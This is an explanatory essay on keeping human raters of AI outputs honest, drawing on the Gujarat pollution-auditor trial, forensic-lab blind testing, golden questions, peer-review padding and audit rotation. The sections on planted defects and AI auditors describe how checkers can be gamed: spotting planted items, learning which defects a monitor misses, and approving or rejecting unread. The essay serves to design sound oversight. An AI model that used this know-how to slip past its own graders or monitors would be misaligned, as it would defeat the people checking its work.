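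### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the regulator. A plant could pick an auditor known for favourable reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, concluded that auditors often skipped some measurements.

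The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, about half of which they randomly placed under new rules. Each of these plants was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

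Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported that 93% of plants complied, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the whole change, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants under the new rules.

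The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, mostly because the dirtiest plants had made cuts. A few extreme readings account for part of that difference, and capping them shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. In AI development, the equivalent would be engineers fixing a fault because raters had stopped approving it.

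The new rules were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. They also probably depend on one another. Repeat visits do less good if plants can still reward a lenient auditor with more business, and random assignment does less good if the fee doesn't cover the work. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but it began for all of those auditors at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

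The regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to.

Many Gujarat auditors were apparently inventing readings, which is worse than approving a summary after a quick skim. The colleges could also check a reading by repeating the measurement with the same equipment, whereas two people grading an AI output can interpret the same rubric differently. The trial is good evidence that independence and re-checking can reduce false approvals, but its 80% reduction is a poor forecast for AI grading.

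### Paying the same for either verdict

A developer recreates the conflict of interest in Gujarat's old audit system if the team that built a model chooses the raters who judge it, or if a vendor loses business by reporting bad results. To avoid this, someone outside the team can assign the raters, set their fee in advance and pay it from a separate budget. The fee should cover the extra time that a rejection takes.

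In the earlier model of when checking is worthwhile, a rejection takes the rater six unpaid minutes. Paying for that time leaves a rater who has already noticed a defect with no financial reason to hide it. But it hardly affects whether raters look for defects. If 5% of outputs are defective, the audit rate needed to make checking worthwhile falls only from 128% to 125%, which is still impossible.

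Paying raters for the full time a check takes makes more difference. A rater paid for five minutes to do a ten-minute check is like an auditor paid 24,000 rupees for 40,000 rupees' worth of work. But a rater can take even a generous fixed fee and skip the work, so the client still has to re-check some of the ratings.

### Grading a sample again

In a blind re-review, the client picks a random sample of a rater's submitted approvals. It removes the rater's scores and comments and mixes in some rejected outputs, because an auditor who received only approvals would know the earlier verdict. The auditor then grades each output from scratch. If the two verdicts differ, a third person decides without knowing who gave which.

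Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second can expose disagreements. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a laboratory in Houston, Texas, checks whether bullets came from the same gun. A second examiner normally sees the first one's notes and conclusions. The laboratory hid them in 40 cases, and in eight of those the two examiners initially reached different conclusions. They settled all eight by discussion. The laboratory gives no matching figure for ordinary checks, so some of these disagreements might have come up anyway.

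The number of audits a client needs depends on how rare the defects are. If a share *q* of a rater's approvals is defective, the chance of finding no defects in *n* random audits is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, assuming the auditor recognises every defect.

| Share of approvals that are defective | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

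If an audit of 60 random approvals finds no defects, the same formula lets the client be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rater's approvals are defective. A clean audit of only ten approvals is much weaker evidence. In the batch of 100 outputs described earlier, 12 of the 88 approvals were defective, yet a random audit of ten would miss all 12 about one time in five.

One defect doesn't prove that a rater is careless, since careful raters miss some too. To reliably tell a rater whose approvals are 5% defective from one whose approvals are 10% defective, a client would need to audit more than 400 approvals from each.

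Auditing only approvals can't give the false-approval rate either, because that rate also depends on how many defects the rater caught. Suppose an auditor re-checks 44 of the 88 approvals and finds six defects, which suggests about 12 among all 88. The auditor then re-checks all 12 returned outputs and agrees that eight were defective. The rater therefore approved about 12 of 20 defective outputs, a false-approval rate of about 60%.

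All these figures are too optimistic if auditors miss defects. An auditor who misses one defect in five, at random, needs 36 audits instead of 29. If the auditor misses the same defects as the rater, no number of audits will reveal them. All 12 experts in the *EduPanel* experiment accepted a mistake about DNA replication, so a thirteenth with similar training might well have accepted it too. Auditors therefore need different expertise from the raters, better sources or more time. They also need to have no stake in the verdict. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings could never audit those plants, so they had no future business with the plants to protect.

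### Planting known defects

A client can plant a defect instead of waiting for an audit to find a natural one. For example, it might take an accurate summary of the factory article, change "before the summer" to "in the spring", and put it in a rater's queue. If the rater approves the summary, the client knows immediately that the approval is wrong.

Suppose a share *s* of the outputs in the queue are planted and the client catches every false approval of one. The other symbols are the same as in the earlier model. Checking is worthwhile for the rater when

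*s·d·*(*F* − *w·r*) + (1 − *s*)*·p·d·*(*a·F* − *w·r*) > *w·c*

The part before the plus sign is what the rater gains by catching planted defects, and the part after it is the gain from catching natural ones. As before, a minute is worth $0.50, a check takes 10 minutes and finds 80% of defects, a rejection takes 6 minutes, and each false approval that the client discovers costs the rater $100. If 5% of natural outputs are defective and the client audits 10% of approvals, the formula becomes

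77.6*s* + 0.28(1 − *s*) > 5

so *s* has to be at least 6.1%.

| Natural outputs that are defective | Audit rate needed without planted items | Planted share needed with a 10% audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 128% (impossible) | 6.1% |
| 1% | 628% (impossible) | 6.4% |

Yin and colleagues proposed planted tasks because the share needed barely rises as the model improves. Even without random audits, the share needed at a 5% defect rate would be only 6.6%, though the client would then have no direct measure of how many natural defects get through. Planted tasks also discourage raters from knowingly passing defects. In the 5% example, more than half of the defective outputs in the queue are planted, and raters can't tell which ones.

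This result depends on the $100 loss. If a false approval costs the rater only $20, about 37% of the queue would have to be planted. If it costs $5, no planted share is enough. A careful rater also spends $8 worth of paid time checking and rejecting each planted item, so six of them add about 10% to the $500 cost of checking 100 outputs, plus the cost of creating them.

Planted items measure the false-approval rate directly. If a rater approves 18 of 30, the estimate is 60%, with a plausible range of roughly 40% to 75%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of defect the client planted. In the emissions experiment, people caught most misspelled or invented numbers but missed most figures that broke the counting rules. A client that planted only typing errors would think its raters were much better than they are.

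Planting test questions is harder when raters compare two answers and can reasonably disagree. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends test questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. To find them, a client can select the pairs for which a reward model predicts people's preference with the most certainty, then have experts remove doubtful ones. Among the 10% of pairs predicted with the most certainty, the model agreed with human annotators more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets examined.

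In an experiment with 90 annotators, results on these questions predicted a person's accuracy on the other questions better than results on obvious tests such as "Please select the first option" did. But the pairs with the clearest answers may also be the easiest, so a rater who can answer them at a glance might pass the test without checking any facts.

Annotators can also do just enough work to pass. If their effort stayed fixed, adding test questions would quickly reveal who deserved a bonus. But when they adjust their effort to the pass mark, the variance of the result falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). By that formula, going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

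*How Humans Help LLMs* argues that expert checks work poorly for preference ratings because annotators differ, and proposes testing whether each annotator's own answers are consistent. This test can catch people who click at random, but not people who approve everything, because their answers are consistent.

### When raters recognise a planted item

The Houston laboratory also plants fake cases, which by 2018 were meant to make up 5% of its work. Between 2015 and 2018, analysts completed 861 of these and recognised 51, or about 6%, as fake. Some noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat to be a police officer's. One saw that the fingerprints on a crowbar weren't where someone using it would have held it, and another recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection.

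The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a planted case and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts who identify one have to explain what gave it away, which helps the staff disguise the next one. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like this needs at least two full-time employees.

They report that analysts completed every planted case satisfactorily, although in one drug case both an analyst and a supervisor overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination. The planted item can also be wrong. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, because the staff who prepared it had contaminated it. A client that automatically fined raters for missing the expected answer would have penalized the analyst for a correct result.

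Raters grading AI outputs might recognise a planted error without checking the answer, either because the edited sentence doesn't match the style of the text around it or because raters who saw the same item compared notes in an online forum. If they recognise half of the planted items this way, they can reject those and approve the rest unread. The client would then have to raise the planted share in the earlier example from 6.1% to about 11.5%. The client can make planted items harder to spot by using real mistakes from earlier audits and retiring each one after a few uses.

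Concealing tests takes work, but announced tests can be misleading. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made both false-positive and false-negative errors more often on disguised samples than on announced ones.

### Rejecting everything to be safe

Planted defects raise the cost of approving outputs unread, but not of rejecting them unread. When 6.1% of outputs contain planted defects, approving one unread costs the rater about $6.57 on average, the same as checking it. Rejecting it unread costs only $3, for six minutes of paperwork, so rejecting everything is the cheapest option if nobody questions rejections.

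Checking is cheaper than this only if a wrongful rejection costs the rater at least $4 on average. The client could reach that average by auditing 10% of rejections and charging $40 for each wrongful one it finds. It could also plant outputs that experts know to be sound, including some that look suspicious. Letting raters refer uncertain cases to a specialist would protect honest raters from both penalties, but the client would need to watch for raters who refer every difficult case.

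### Auditors who favour long explanations

An auditor who reads a rater's explanation may judge the writing instead of the verdict. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They padded ten reviews of submitted papers with repeated summaries, headings and other useless text, raising the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 people to evaluate either an original or a padded review.

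The padded reviews scored an average of 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Scores for comprehensiveness rose most, although the padding added no new points. The evaluators had reviewed papers themselves, so expertise didn't prevent the bias. However, they might have taken more care if anything had depended on their scores.

If auditors reward long explanations, raters will learn to write more. Objecting then takes more work, which gives raters another reason to approve. In the earlier model, the audit rate needed to stop raters from hiding defects they have found is 3% when a rejection takes 6 minutes and 6% when it takes 12. An auditor should therefore grade the output before reading the rater's explanation, and then use the explanation only to look for anything the auditor missed.

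The same paper gives a reason not to let a model's developers choose the best raters. When authors evaluated reviews of their own papers, they scored favourable reviews 1.4 points higher than unfavourable ones. Goldberg and colleagues compared reviews of similar length that other people had rated about equally, so differences in quality are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Neutral evaluators weren't very consistent. When two of them ranked the same pair of reviews, they disagreed around 30% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random.

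### AI as the auditor

An AI auditor makes it affordable to check every verdict. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid three graduate students $6,480 to grade all the image captions in an experiment. ChatGPT graded them for $11.67, plus a day of programming and running the code.

The experiment tested whether people work differently for an AI judge. The researchers asked 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images, and told some that a graduate student would grade the captions and others that ChatGPT would. Both groups could earn $1 for each caption in the top 30%.

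| | Human judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from graduate students (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |

People who expected an AI judge wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often. The students gave these captions slightly higher grades, while ChatGPT gave them lower ones. Adjusted for length, both sets of grades were lower for this group, by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations.

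The adjustment matters because the students gave about one more point for every extra 100 characters, twice as much as ChatGPT. Some of that extra credit may have been for useful detail, and the choice of judge affected how much people wrote. The result therefore shows lower quality for a given length, but not necessarily worse captions overall. The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and people may expect more from current ones.

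The participants wrote captions and didn't approve anyone else's work, so they were most like raters who have to write critiques. Such raters might paste in more AI-written text if they think only an AI will read it. Almog and colleagues cite earlier research which found that AI review changed both how many mistakes tennis umpires made and what kind. A client that introduces an AI auditor should therefore measure false approvals and false rejections again.

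An AI can also direct human auditors to the most suspicious approvals. If it flagged half of the defective approvals in the batch of 100 and 5% of the sound ones, it would flag six of the 12 defective outputs and about four of the 76 sound ones. A person who checked those ten would find six defects, compared with an average of 1.4 in ten random audits. But the AI would miss the other six, and raters might learn which defects it misses, so the client would still need random human audits to find them.

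### Rotating raters

A client might rotate raters to keep them from becoming loyal to the people they judge, to share out lenient raters fairly, or to compare raters with one another.

Most of the evidence on loyalty comes from financial auditing, where many countries require the partner who leads a company's audit to hand the client over after some years. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied the corrections auditors in China made to their clients' accounts and found better audits in the years just before and after a compulsory change of partner. A new partner may notice things the old one had stopped questioning, and a departing partner may take more care because a successor will see the work.

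Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found little evidence in the United States that a new audit partner brings the benefit of a fresh look. Their data covered 2,385 compulsory partner changes at 3,300 companies, according to the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed, and audits took more hours after a change. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found evidence from Europe in favour of changing the whole audit firm, but describes the wider research as inconclusive.

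Rotation may not break loyalty if people can return. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that partners who went back to a former client after the required break treated it more favourably. Rotation may also fail if the client picks the replacement. Gujarat's old rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. Each plant still chose its next auditor, so firms still benefited from a reputation for leniency.

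Rotation can also waste what people have learned. In Italy, audit firms must rotate after nine years and partners after seven, so some partners take over a client knowing they have little time left with it. According to Sumy National Agrarian University's summary of a 2025 study, these partners have less reason to learn about the client. Raters new to a subject or rubric have a similar problem. If a newcomer needs 15 minutes for a check that takes an experienced rater 10, the share of items with planted errors needed to make checking worthwhile rises from 6.1% to 9.3%.

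Replacing people gradually preserves some of that knowledge. *Staggered Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality* compared audits where two partners left at different times with audits where both left together. Staggered departures were associated with more corrections to clients' draft accounts and fewer later restatements, though firms that stagger departures may also be better run. In the US, Gipper and colleagues found evidence that firms prepare for a change through "shadowing". An AI project could replace half of a team at a time and have newcomers grade some outputs alongside the people they will replace.

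Rotation can make comparisons between models fairer without making anyone less lenient. Suppose one rater scores a point too high, another scores a point too low and two are accurate. If each rates a different model, two models of equal quality could end up two points apart. If all four rate equal shares of every model's outputs, their errors cancel out. But rotation can't correct leniency that all four share.

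The timing of a rotation affects whether the client can compare models and raters. If everyone rates model A in January and model B in February, a difference in scores could mean that the models differ or that the raters' standards have shifted. To distinguish between these explanations, the client can have half of the raters start with each model and swap in February, and mix a few January outputs into the new work without telling the raters.
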